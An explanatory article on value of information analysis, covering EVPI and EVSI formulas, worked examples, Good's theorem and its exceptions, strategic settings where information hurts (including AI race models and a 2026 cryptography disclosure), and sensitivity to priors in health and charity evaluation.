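# Pitfalls and critiques of value of information analysis in practice

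## What does a value of information calculation say, and what does it assume?

Value of information (VoI) analysis estimates how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the person making it learned something first. For example, a health service deciding whether to pay for a new drug can act on existing trials or wait for another one, and a wildlife agency can release frogs at a new site today or test the site for disease first. The VoI is the expected result of learning and then acting, minus the expected result of acting on present knowledge. The method began in economics, and medical researchers and then ecologists later adopted it, as Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues recount in *Beyond expected values* (2023).

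Information has value in this sense only if it could change what someone does. An outcome can be very uncertain even when the choice is clear. ISPOR's *Value of Information Analysis*, an explainer from the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, gives the example of a treatment whose cost-effectiveness estimates vary widely but are all worse than the payer will accept. Resolving that uncertainty would not change the payer's decision.

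### The formulas

An analyst starts by listing the actions *a* that the decision-maker could take and the states *s* that the world could be in. The analyst then gives each state a probability. These probabilities form the prior, which is what the decision-maker believes before any new information arrives. The analyst also gives each pairing of an action with a state a value V(a, s), in whatever unit matters to the decision, such as money, years of healthy life or surviving turtles. Someone who must decide now takes the action with the highest expected value. That action is worth maxₐ E( V(a, s) ), where E is the probability-weighted average over states and maxₐ is the maximum over the available actions.

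The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the true state for certain:

EVPI = E( maxₐ V(a, s) ) − maxₐ E( V(a, s) )

The term before the minus sign is the expected value of choosing after learning the true state, and the term after it is the expected value of choosing without knowing it. No study can do better than reveal the true state, so EVPI is the most that any study of the question could be worth. An analyst can often stop there, because no study is worth doing if the cheapest useful one costs more than the EVPI.

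Real studies leave some doubt. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a particular imperfect study, before its costs. With *x* for the study's result,

EVSI = E( maxₐ E( V(a, s) | x ) ) − maxₐ E( V(a, s) )

The inner average uses the probabilities as they stand after the result *x*, and the outer one runs over all the results that the study might produce. To get the net value of information, the analyst then subtracts what the research costs and what the decision-maker loses because action waits for the result:

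Net value = EVSI − cost of research − cost of delay

Health economists also calculate the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), which *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines as the maximum expected benefit from further research on a single input to a model. In an invented example from ISPOR, perfect information about everything would be worth $2 million over five years, and perfect information about survival alone would be worth $1.5 million. Funders can use such figures to decide which inputs to consider first.

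### A choice between two options

Suppose someone must choose between option A, which pays 60 for certain, and option B, which pays 100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. B pays 50 on average, so a person deciding now takes A.

If that person could learn in advance what B will pay, they would take B in the half of cases where it pays 100 and A in the other half, where they would get 60. Their average payoff would be 80, compared with 60 without the information, so EVPI is 20.

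Now suppose only a test is available, and it is right 80% of the time whether or not B will pay. Half the time the result is favourable. The probability that B pays then rises to 0.8, B becomes worth 80, and the chooser switches to it. The other half of the time the result is unfavourable, B is worth 20, and the chooser stays with A, which is worth 60. The average of 80 and 60 is 70, which is 10 more than the value of choosing A without the test, so EVSI is 10.

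| What the chooser learns first | What the chooser does | Expected payoff | Gain over deciding now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Takes A | 60 | none |
| The result of a test that is right 80% of the time | Takes B after a favourable result, otherwise A | 70 | 10 (EVSI) |
| What B will pay | Takes B if it pays 100, otherwise A | 80 | 20 (EVPI) |

If the test costs 4 and the wait costs another 3, its net value is 3. At a total cost of 12, the chooser should skip it even though it is accurate. A test has value here only if it is more than 60% accurate, and its value rises from there to 20 for a perfect test. A favourable result from a test that is right 55% of the time makes B worth 55, which is still less than 60. Such a test gives some evidence about B, but on its own it is worth nothing because the chooser would pick A whatever the result.

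Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns against the colloquial definition of the value of information as the change in expected value from before learning to after, which can confuse it with good news. Suppose the chooser discovers that A will pay 70 instead of 60. Their expected value rises by 10, but they were going to take A anyway, so the discovery had no value for the decision.

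An expected value also doesn't show how much the possible outcomes vary. The 80% test is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing. Akinlotan and colleagues found the same pattern for a disease test at a potential frog release site. The EVSI was about 10 frogs, but there was a 40% chance that the result would not change the decision. In a second case, a trial release of turtles would raise expected survival by only 3%, yet had a 94% chance of improving the design of the full reintroduction. The researchers propose reporting such probabilities next to the EVSI. A manager who would have to justify a wasted survey has good reason to want them, but someone who cares only about the average doesn't need them.

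### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

A theorem helps explain why both kinds of information in the two-option example have positive value. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that a person who maximises expected utility (value as that person ranks the outcomes) never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies as forerunners a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931 and an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

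The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld sets out the proof in terms of conditional expectation. Let a₀ be the best action on present knowledge.

1. Whatever the result *x*, the best action in light of *x* is at least as good as a₀ in light of *x*: maxₐ E( V(a, s) | x ) ≥ E( V(a₀, s) | x ).
2. Since this holds for every result, it holds for the average over results: E( maxₐ E( V(a, s) | x ) ) ≥ E( E( V(a₀, s) | x ) ).
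3. By the law of conditional expectation, the revised expectations for a₀ average out to the original one, so the right-hand side equals E( V(a₀, s) ), the value of deciding now.

EVSI therefore cannot be negative. It is positive whenever there is some chance that the result would make another action strictly better than a₀.

The decision-maker can always ignore the test result. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, describes evidence as an increase in the number of plans that a person can follow. Adding plans cannot lower the value of the best one. Without the test, someone choosing between A and B has two plans, worth 60 and 50. With the test, they keep those two and gain two more: take B only after a favourable result, worth 70, or take B only after an unfavourable one, worth 40.

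### What the proof needs

Good's argument covers a person who has one probability distribution and maximises expected utility. If either condition doesn't hold, the result can fail. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that people who hold a range of probabilities, and follow some well-known rules for choosing with such a range, might pay to avoid free data. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets a cautious person give extra weight to bad outcomes, has a similar consequence. In Ye's example, such a person prefers the safer of two lotteries now and declines a free test because they foresee that it might lead them to choose the riskier one.

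Step 3 requires expectations that obey the law of conditional expectation. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld identify a technical exception, in which the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases do not add up to the probability of the whole. A more ordinary worry is that people misread evidence. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that someone who is unsure they will update correctly can have good reason to refuse free, relevant information.

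Ye gives an extreme case. The hand of an unmarked clock points to one of four equally likely positions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. From a distance, a viewer can tell only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two beside it. The viewer may bet that the position is even or that it is odd, and either bet wins 40 cents or loses 60. Without looking, the viewer declines both bets. If the hand is at 1 and the viewer looks, they learn that it is at 4, 1 or 2, become two-thirds confident that the number is even, bet on even and lose. They also bet wrongly at every other position, so a viewer who looks always loses 60 cents. This happens because the viewer cannot tell exactly what they have learned. Each position produces a different set of three candidates, so anyone who recognised the set would know where the hand was.

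The information must also be free, and Ye counts time and lost opportunities as costs along with money. It also must not be unpleasant in itself. In Seidenfeld's example, a taxi driver taking a passenger to a mystery play threatens to reveal the ending. The passenger could ignore the ending in every later decision but would still pay the driver not to tell, because knowing it would spoil the evening.

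Finally, the probabilities of the states must not depend on the choice to look. A survey team violates this condition if it disturbs a nesting colony and changes the number of birds there. The condition is most likely to fail when other people notice that someone has looked and change their behaviour in response.

Ye argues that several of these exceptions disappear for a resolute person, one who is certain to follow whichever plan looked best before the evidence came in. The clock viewer who has resolved to decline both bets can look and lose nothing. This is a good reply for an ideal reasoner, but it is less reassuring for a committee whose members will reargue the decision once they see the result. Most applied work avoids the dispute because analysts assume a single prior and expected-value maximisation from the start. Other assumptions pose a greater risk to their figures.

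### What the calculation takes for granted in practice

An analyst has to list the right options and the right states before applying any formula. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* (Heaps and Gavan, 2026) describes an Irish study in which the result depended heavily on the price options considered. The study compared tisagenlecleucel, a cancer treatment made from a patient's own cells, with chemotherapy for a type of lymphoma. At the list price of €301,762, the treatment had no chance of meeting the Irish standard of cost-effectiveness, and the EVPI over ten years was €0. When the researchers lowered the price in the model until the treatment just met the standard, the EVPI rose to €3,989,438, although the medical evidence was the same. The €0 result meant that nothing doctors might learn about the treatment would justify paying the list price. It probably did not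 mean that they already knew enough, because the evidence on the treatment came from a trial of 115 patients with no comparison group. An analyst who leaves a price cut off the list of options may therefore report that research has no value when it could be worth millions of euros.

The result must also arrive before the decision. Akinlotan and colleagues restrict their analysis to cases with a fixed order of events, in which the manager decides whether to collect data, collects it, and then acts once at a set time. A survey whose results arrive after the frogs have gone to their new site has no value for that release, whatever value the formula gives. Even when the result comes in time, waiting for it can do harm if the problem grows in the meantime.

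A value of information calculation also assumes that someone will act on what they learn. In the two-option example, the test is worth 10 only if the chooser will switch to B after a favourable result. If a committee has already settled on A, the test is worth nothing to it. Health systems have a similar problem. ISPOR notes that the bodies that pay for treatment are mostly not the bodies that pay for research, so a payer who finds the evidence too weak may have no power to make anyone collect more.

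### Where people use it

Value of information analysis is most developed in health research, where it attracts interest because so much money is at stake. The ten largest public and philanthropic funders spent $37.1 billion on health research in 2013, according to *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*. An ISPOR task force has published guidance for people who adopt treatments or fund studies, beginning with *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020). Conservation scientists use the method to decide whether monitoring is worth its cost. Some people who compare charities also use it, and an early example is Tomasik, who writes on how to do the most good with limited resources.

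Value of information (VoI) analysis is recommended much more widely than it is used. In *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making*, Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues followed a Dutch decision about breast cancer screening and judged the method "a long way from being standard use". The obstacles they found included problems with the analysis itself, the skills and attitudes of the people involved, and how their organisations worked. A later survey by Grimm, Glynn and colleagues, *A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, covered Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway. Of these, only the Netherlands required VoI analysis from companies seeking public funding for a treatment.

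ISPOR says the Dutch agency's 2024 guideline made it the first in the world to require the analysis. *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal* (Soares, Perelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a guide that seems to conflict with that claim. The Portuguese guide has been in force since 2020 and instructs companies to calculate EVPI in every submission. It is unclear whether they do so or whether the figure affects any decision, because nobody has systematically collected evidence on how the guide works in practice.

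Published VoI analyses are also few and limited where the need looks greatest. Advanced cell therapies reach the market with small trials and very high prices, and calls for more data follow almost every launch. Heaps and Gavan searched the literature up to May 2025 and found three VoI analyses of such therapies. All three reported EVPI, but none estimated EVSI or compared a particular study's benefit with its cost, which a funder would need to do before paying for the study.

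## When does more information leave people worse off?

Free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker, but this guarantee often fails when other people are involved. A rival or trading partner who knows that someone has the information may act differently, which can leave the informed person with worse options. Ignoring the information doesn't solve the problem, because the others may not believe that anyone would ignore it.

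### A game in which knowledge costs both players

Seidenfeld takes a standard example from Martin Osborne's textbook *An Introduction to Game Theory*. A fair coin lands heads or tails. A row player picks Top or Bottom and a column player picks Left, Middle or Right, without seeing each other's choices. When the adjustable parameter in Osborne's version is 1/3, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

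| Coin and row player's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Top | 1, 2/3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Heads, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Tails, Top | 1, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Tails, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player sees the coin, the column player does best with Left whichever row the other player picks. Left gives 2 against Bottom, where Middle and Right each average 1.5, and 2/3 against Top, where they each average 1/2. The row player can work this out and picks Bottom, so both get 2.

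Now suppose the column player sees the coin, and the row player knows this. Whatever the row player does, the column player does better with Right than Left after heads, and better with Middle than Left after tails. Bottom would then give the row player nothing, so the row player chooses Top and both players get 1. The information was free and accurate, but its value to the column player was −1.

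The column player would like to promise to play Left regardless of the coin. But if the row player believed the promise and chose Bottom, the column player could break it and collect 3 instead of 2. Only a binding promise would restore the payoff of 2.

If the column player sees the coin in secret, the row player still picks Bottom, and the column player gets 3 while the row player gets nothing. Seeing the coin is therefore worth +1 to the column player when it is done in secret and −1 when the row player knows about it. Suspicion alone can also hurt the column player. If the row player thinks it more likely than not that the column player has looked, the row player will choose Top, and a column player who hasn't looked then gets only 2/3.

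Seeing a rival's move before choosing your own can also leave you worse off. Bertschinger and colleagues point out in *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) that this happens to the second mover in any game where moving first is an advantage. Suppose two firms with no production costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they choose output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm, the follower, will see the other's output before choosing its own, the leader can safely make 6 units, because the follower's best response is then to make only 3. The leader earns 18 and the better-informed follower earns 9.

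### News that destroys insurance

The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) describes another way information can do harm. People can insure each other against a loss only while they don't know who will suffer it.

Suppose two people each own 100, and a flood will destroy everything owned by one of them, with each equally likely to be the victim. Both dislike risk, and their utility from a sum of money is its square root. If they agree to share whatever survives, each has 50 for certain, which gives a utility of about 7.1. If a forecaster publicly names the victim before they sign, the other person has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, which gives an expected utility of 5, the same as having 25 for certain. The forecast leaves each of them worse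 off by the equivalent of 25, and each would pay up to that much to delay it until they had signed.

If the early forecast let the victim save property worth more than about 17 of the 100, both people in this example would instead prefer to have it, even though it would still end the insurance. They would do better still by signing the agreement first and hearing the forecast afterwards. Genetic testing raises the same problem for health insurance, since a test may guide treatment and also reveal who will be expensive to insure.

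### Races in which the teams know their strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

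A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level, and compare what happens when the teams know different things.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a capability range μ of 2.

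- **No information.** Neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety from 1 by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/2. It also adds δ to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team cuts corners and the risk of disaster is 0.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability and sets its safety at half that number. Weak teams take the most risk because they will probably lose otherwise. The stronger team wins, with an average capability of 4/3 and an average safety of 2/3, so the risk is 1/3.
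- **Public information.** Both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team has nothing to lose and will drop every precaution, so the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead. In a quarter of races the lead is at least 1, and the leader takes full precautions. Close races are very dangerous, and the overall risk is 5/12.

Each team's own expected payoff falls from 1/2 with no information to 1/3 with private information and 7/24 with public information. Both would be better off if nobody had measured anything. The risks for other capability ranges follow from the same formulas:

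| Capability range μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/12 | 11/48 |

Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was always lowest when teams knew nobody's capability, including their own, but that public information was sometimes safer than private information. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 1, for example, the risk is 5/9 with private information and 5/12 with public information. They defended the odd assumption that a team might not know its own capability by pointing out that in 2013 nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That assumption is harder to defend now that developers publish test scores with each new model.

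In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states, so a lead only raises the chance of winning. How much it does so depends on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives a 95% chance. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match the earlier model.

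Learning a rival's capability has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has little risk of losing. States that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. When small leads are decisive, the second effect is stronger, and public information is riskier than private information. When luck matters more, a small cut in safety improves a state's odds less, so states in a close race have less reason to make one, and public information becomes safer than private information. In an example with a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at an *m* of 6. Having no information is at least as safe as having private information for any value of *m*.

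These are models, and nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness in a real AI race. The figure of 5/12 follows from the modeling assumptions and is not an estimate of the danger from any actual technology.

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical illustrations. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and the Soviets had 4, so accurate public information might have slowed the build-up. Public information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of the satellite Sputnik revealed a small Soviet lead and President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme a higher priority. These cases fit the theory but hardly test it, because they involve the same two rivals in the same years, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was itself a long-range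 missile. They also don't show how much safety the states gave up, only how fast they built things.

### Information hazards

Armstrong and colleagues describe their result as an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three, had defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of his types bear on decisions about research. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details, such as the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to the dangerous part of what is already public. In a *knowing-too-much hazard*, having the information makes someone a target.

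A standard VoI calculation covers only the finder's own decision. To judge whether the research is good overall, an analyst also has to count how the result would affect other people if it spread, which can be negative even when the finder gains a great deal. The harm also depends on what others would have discovered anyway. If attackers would have found a method on their own a month later, publishing it gives them one extra month. A finder who can keep the result secret may still want to do research that would be too dangerous to publish.

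### Announcing a weakness and withholding the method

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had to make such a choice in 2026. The choice had been fairly easy in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use.

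The findings behind the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, were more sensitive. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before they told the public. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

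The information was valuable to the finders because it led both companies to bring forward their own move to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. The public warning could help other defenders too. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) notes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so an organisation that switches sooner leaves less for them to collect. But attackers also learn from the warning that there is something to find. In Bostrom's terms, the companies accepted some idea hazard and tried to limit the data hazard.

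Secrecy also harms defenders. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026), people speculated about the missing details, and some feared that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that frightened organisations may rush their upgrades, which costs more than a planned change and can take important systems down. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise silence, so they can't correct the rumours. Despite the secrecy, one cryptographic engineer guessed at the affected algorithms from the ones that the government's advice singled out.

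Outsiders also cannot check a result they haven't seen. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about the July findings, explains that anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers secret keys. A subtle speed-up like the AES result is much harder to verify. Even a computer-checked proof may need human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. For the December findings, the public has to trust the companies and the government that the weakness exists and that it poses no immediate threat.

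Most organisations can't repair an algorithm whose mathematics is broken. They can only replace it, as the official advice already tells them to do. Knowing the algorithm's name would help them decide which systems to replace first. Knowing the method would help them little, though it would help researchers check whether the replacements have a similar flaw, and it would help an attacker enormously. The companies therefore had a stronger case for hiding the method than for hiding the name.

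Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries may make the same discoveries. Goldwasser, a prize-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, credits much of the strength of modern cryptography to decades of open inquiry and independent review. One compromise is to show results to a trusted group of outsiders. Schneier (*Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, 2026) reports that experts have formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to examine weaknesses that AI systems find. The group can provide a check only if companies and governments show it the unpublished work.

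### When information helps every player

In *Positive Value of Information in Games* (2003), Bruno Bassan, Olivier Gossner, Marco Scarsini and Shmuel Zamir identified a class of games in which everyone benefits from more information. Their condition is that, with the extra information, some achievable outcome is best for every player. That outcome is an equilibrium, and no player does better in any equilibrium with less information. A rescue team whose members all want only to find a missing hiker meets the condition. The players may still need to coordinate, because worse equilibria may also exist. Osborne's game fails the condition because the row player can't get their best payoff, 2, when the column player gets theirs, 3.

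In a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, extra information never lowers the equilibrium payoff of the player who receives it. Information can therefore hurt the person who has it, or hurt everybody, only when the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. This is true of most trade and of the technology races in the models above.

An analyst working on such a problem should compare whole games, working out what everyone would do if nobody gathered the information and what they would do if somebody did, including who would know about it. For example, a health service that commissions a drug trial should ask whether the manufacturer will change its price when it hears of the trial. If the reactions make the information harmful, changing the order of events may help, as when the two neighbours sign their agreement before the flood forecast.

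Secrecy is a less reliable remedy. If the row player in Osborne's game knows that the column player could look at the coin for free without anyone noticing, the row player will assume that the column player has looked and choose Top. The column player should then be willing to pay up to 1 for a way to prove that they had not looked.

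## How much does the answer depend on the prior, the model and looking one step ahead?

A VoI figure depends heavily on the probabilities and the model behind it, even when nobody else reacts to what a decision-maker learns. In the two-option example, A pays a sure 60 and B pays 100 or nothing. The 80% test was worth 10 when B had an even chance of paying 100, but with other priors the same test is worth anything from 0 to 14.4.

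### The prior

| Prior probability that B pays | Choice without the test | EVSI of the 80% test | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0 | 8 |
| 0.3 | A | 1.2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | A | 10 | 20 |
| 0.6 | Either | 14.4 | 24 |
| 0.9 | B | 0 | 6 |

At a prior of 0.6, both options are worth 60, so any relevant evidence can decide the choice. The further the prior is from 0.6, the stronger the evidence must be to change the choice. The chooser still takes A if a favourable result raises B's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, and still takes B if an unfavourable result lowers it from 0.9 to 0.69. The test has value only for priors between about 0.27 and 0.86.

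This makes overconfidence hard to correct. Suppose the evidence supports a prior of 0.6, but the chooser feels sure of B and uses 0.9. The chooser will calculate that the test is worth nothing and skip it, even though it is worth 14.4 under the 0.6 prior.

Disagreement between experts causes a similar problem. If one expert's prior is 0.3 and another's is 0.9, the test is worth 1.2 to the first and 0 to the second, which suggests that it isn't worth running. But someone who trusts them equally has a prior of 0.6, which makes the test worth 14.4.

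Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, found the same pattern in a standard model of chemotherapy side effects. The model compares usual care with a drug that keeps some patients out of hospital. Iskandar combined three readings of the evidence on the drug's effect with two estimates of the baseline risk and two of hospital mortality, which gave 12 defensible priors. Under the main prior, the drug was better by about £150 per patient and the EVPI was £329. Across all 12, the EVPI ranged from £84 to £349, and the preferred treatment varied. Mixtures of the 12 priors raised the maximum to £514, where the two treatments were equally good.

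Iskandar proposes comparing the whole range with the threshold value that would justify more research. At a threshold of £50 per patient, perfect information is worth having under every prior, and at £800 it is worth having under none. At £250 the answer depends on the prior, which an analyst who reported only the £329 would miss. But the range depends on which priors the analyst includes, and far-fetched ones can make almost any conclusion look uncertain.

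### Should donors prefer options with weaker evidence?

In *The Moral Value of Information*, the philosopher Amanda Askell (2017) argued that when two projects have equal expected value, donors should generally prefer the one with less evidence behind it, because trying it will teach them more. Many people would instinctively choose the one with more evidence. Askell was responding to a worry from the charity evaluator GiveWell that expected-value reasoning can lead donors to fund medical research on a wild guess instead of using the same money to save a child for certain.

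The argument rests on resilience, which is how little someone expects a probability to move as more evidence comes in. An untested coin and a coin that landed heads on half of its million flips both have a 50% chance of heads next time. Five heads in a row should change a person's view of the untested coin a lot and of the tested coin hardly at all.

In Askell's main example, doctors prescribe a new drug that is equally likely to add 2 or 10 years of life. Well-tested alternatives add 5 years on average, and either treatment costs $100. A $5,000 trial would settle which figure is right for the new drug. If it adds only 2 years, doctors would switch and each later patient would gain 3 years, so the trial adds an average of 1.5 years per later patient. The $5,000 would otherwise buy 50 treatments worth 300 years of life, so these figures imply a break-even point of about 200 patients (300 divided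 by 1.5), not the 2,000 given in the transcript.

To see how widely the argument applies, suppose the choice in the two-option example recurs, B has the same payoff every time, and trying B once reveals that payoff.

- At a prior of 0.6, trying B costs nothing on average and gains 24 on each later choice.
- At 0.5, trying B costs 10 and gains 20 on each later choice, so it pays off after one repeat.
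- At 0.2, trying B costs 40 and gains 8 on each later choice, so it pays off only after more than five repeats.

Askell acknowledged in a later chapter, *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information* (2019), that the prior matters. Someone with a sceptical prior may need a lot of positive evidence before any project looks much better than doing nothing. For that person, an untested project will rarely match a proven one in expected value, and the case for trying it is closer to the one at 0.2.

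Peter Hurford, who writes about comparing charities, argued against unproven causes in 2013. He advised donors who want to do good directly to choose a proven charity such as the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides bed nets. He accepted that an unproven cause might be worth funding for the information, as long as donors would see whether it succeeded. But he thought people learn more by working on such a cause than by giving money to it.

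One critic replied that a donation can pay for an employee who gathers the same information and shares it. Hurford answered that few people seemed interested in doing so. Others objected that AMF's effects on the far future are also unproven, because researchers have hardly studied them. Hurford conceded this but doubted that anyone could reliably buy a larger effect on the far future.

Askell and Hurford disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both arguments require an observable result and a later decision that depends on it, preferably one involving much more money. A small trial of a health programme can meet both conditions, but a project intended to affect the distant future often can't, because its results won't arrive in time to guide the next grant.

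### A ratio of 7 trillion to one

GiveDirectly gives cash to poor households. In *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* (2022), Sam Nolan calculated the value of knowing the charity's exact cost-effectiveness when choosing between it and GiveWell's other recommended charities. The information was worth buying only if the funding at stake was about 7 trillion times its cost. The ratio is so large because, in Nolan's model, GiveDirectly is almost certainly worse than the alternatives.

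An analyst can reproduce the rough size of this figure from a follow-up by Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao, which measured value in doublings of one person's consumption for a year. AMF produced 0.0384 doublings per dollar on average, and GiveDirectly's 95% interval ran from 0.00167 to 0.00682. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), GiveDirectly has about six chances in a trillion of beating AMF's average, and the required ratio is about 3 trillion.

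The answer depends almost entirely on the far tail of that distribution. An earlier post on the same model, *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell's GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, gives an interval of $131 to $1,185 for the cost of one doubling. With that wider interval, the ratio falls to about 12 million. Most of the uncertainty estimates behind that interval were best guesses.

The calculation also leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. A commenter on Nolan's post warned against confusing confidence within an argument with confidence in the argument. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the model has missed something and cash is really twice as good as AMF, the required ratio drops to about 1,000. Nolan and colleagues acknowledged that none of their models allowed for model error, and that they had treated very long tails as mistakes and "fixed" them.

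Later evidence went beyond the 2022 interval, the top of which was only about twice GiveWell's estimate at the time. In *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024), GiveWell raised its estimate for GiveDirectly's main programme to 3 to 4 times the previous figure. It did not change its funding, because it believed that the programmes it supported were still at least twice as cost-effective. Nolan was therefore right that the information would not change this choice, but that conclusion depended only on a wide gap between the charities, while the figure of 7 trillion also depended on an accurate estimate of the distribution's tail.

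Nolan and colleagues found a much better case for studying New Incentives, which encourages vaccination, than for studying GiveDirectly. Its expected value of 0.052 was slightly below the leading charity's 0.061, and its interval was wide, from 0.014 to 0.117. They calculated that perfect information about New Incentives could justify spending up to 10.3% of the budget, compared with 0% for GiveDirectly. This fits the two-option example, since research is worth most when the options are close and the uncertainty is large.

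### What the model leaves out

Research on cash could also change how GiveWell judged other charities, because it compared them with GiveDirectly. GiveWell's *University of California, Berkeley*, a 2022 page about a follow-up study of cash transfers, mentions that the results could change its view of other programmes. Nolan's calculation left out this benefit because it covered only the choice of which charity to fund.

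The same thing happens to any option, state or later decision that an analyst leaves out. In the two-option example, discovering a third option that pays 90 for certain would be worth 30 to someone about to take A. An analyst who had listed only A and B would have valued the search for it at zero. Standard calculations assume the model's structure is correct, and according to *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021), researchers still need to study how well the results hold up when it isn't.

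A model can also miss connections between options. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) gives the example of a farmer choosing between fertilisers. A farmer who understands that nitrogen affects the crop can learn about several fertilisers from one trial. If an analyst treats the fertilisers as unrelated, the model will include only what the trial shows about one of them.

*When is a model good enough?* (Strong and Oakley, 2014) describes a way to estimate the value of improving a model. The analyst breaks the model into its component calculations and adds an error term to each for the gap between its output and the truth. The analyst then assigns probabilities to the possible sizes of each error and calculates the value of learning all the errors. The result is roughly an upper limit on the value of a better model. Because people can judge these errors only crudely, the ranges assumed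 for them should be wide.

Poh and Horvitz, in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, had earlier worked out the expected gain from adding a variable, such as wind speed in a model of the weather for a party. Their method requires the analyst to estimate in advance what the new variable might show. Both approaches work for gaps the analyst already suspects, but neither can value an option nobody has thought of.

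Missing structure might help explain why VoI studies in ecology often suggest that more data will not substantially improve management, a pattern that Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues observe in *Why shouldn't I collect more data?* (2024). Ecologists tend to expect the opposite. *When do we need more data?* (2015), a primer on the method, describes them as continually advocating further research on the assumption that it will lead to better decisions.

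The studies may well be right, since data can teach an ecologist a great deal about a species without changing the best way to manage it. But a model with three actions and two hypotheses leaves out the value of a surprise that suggests a fourth action. Analysts could add plausible actions and later decisions to the model and see whether the value of information rises. If it stays low, the ecologists need a reason for the survey other than better management.

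### Problems with a single summary number

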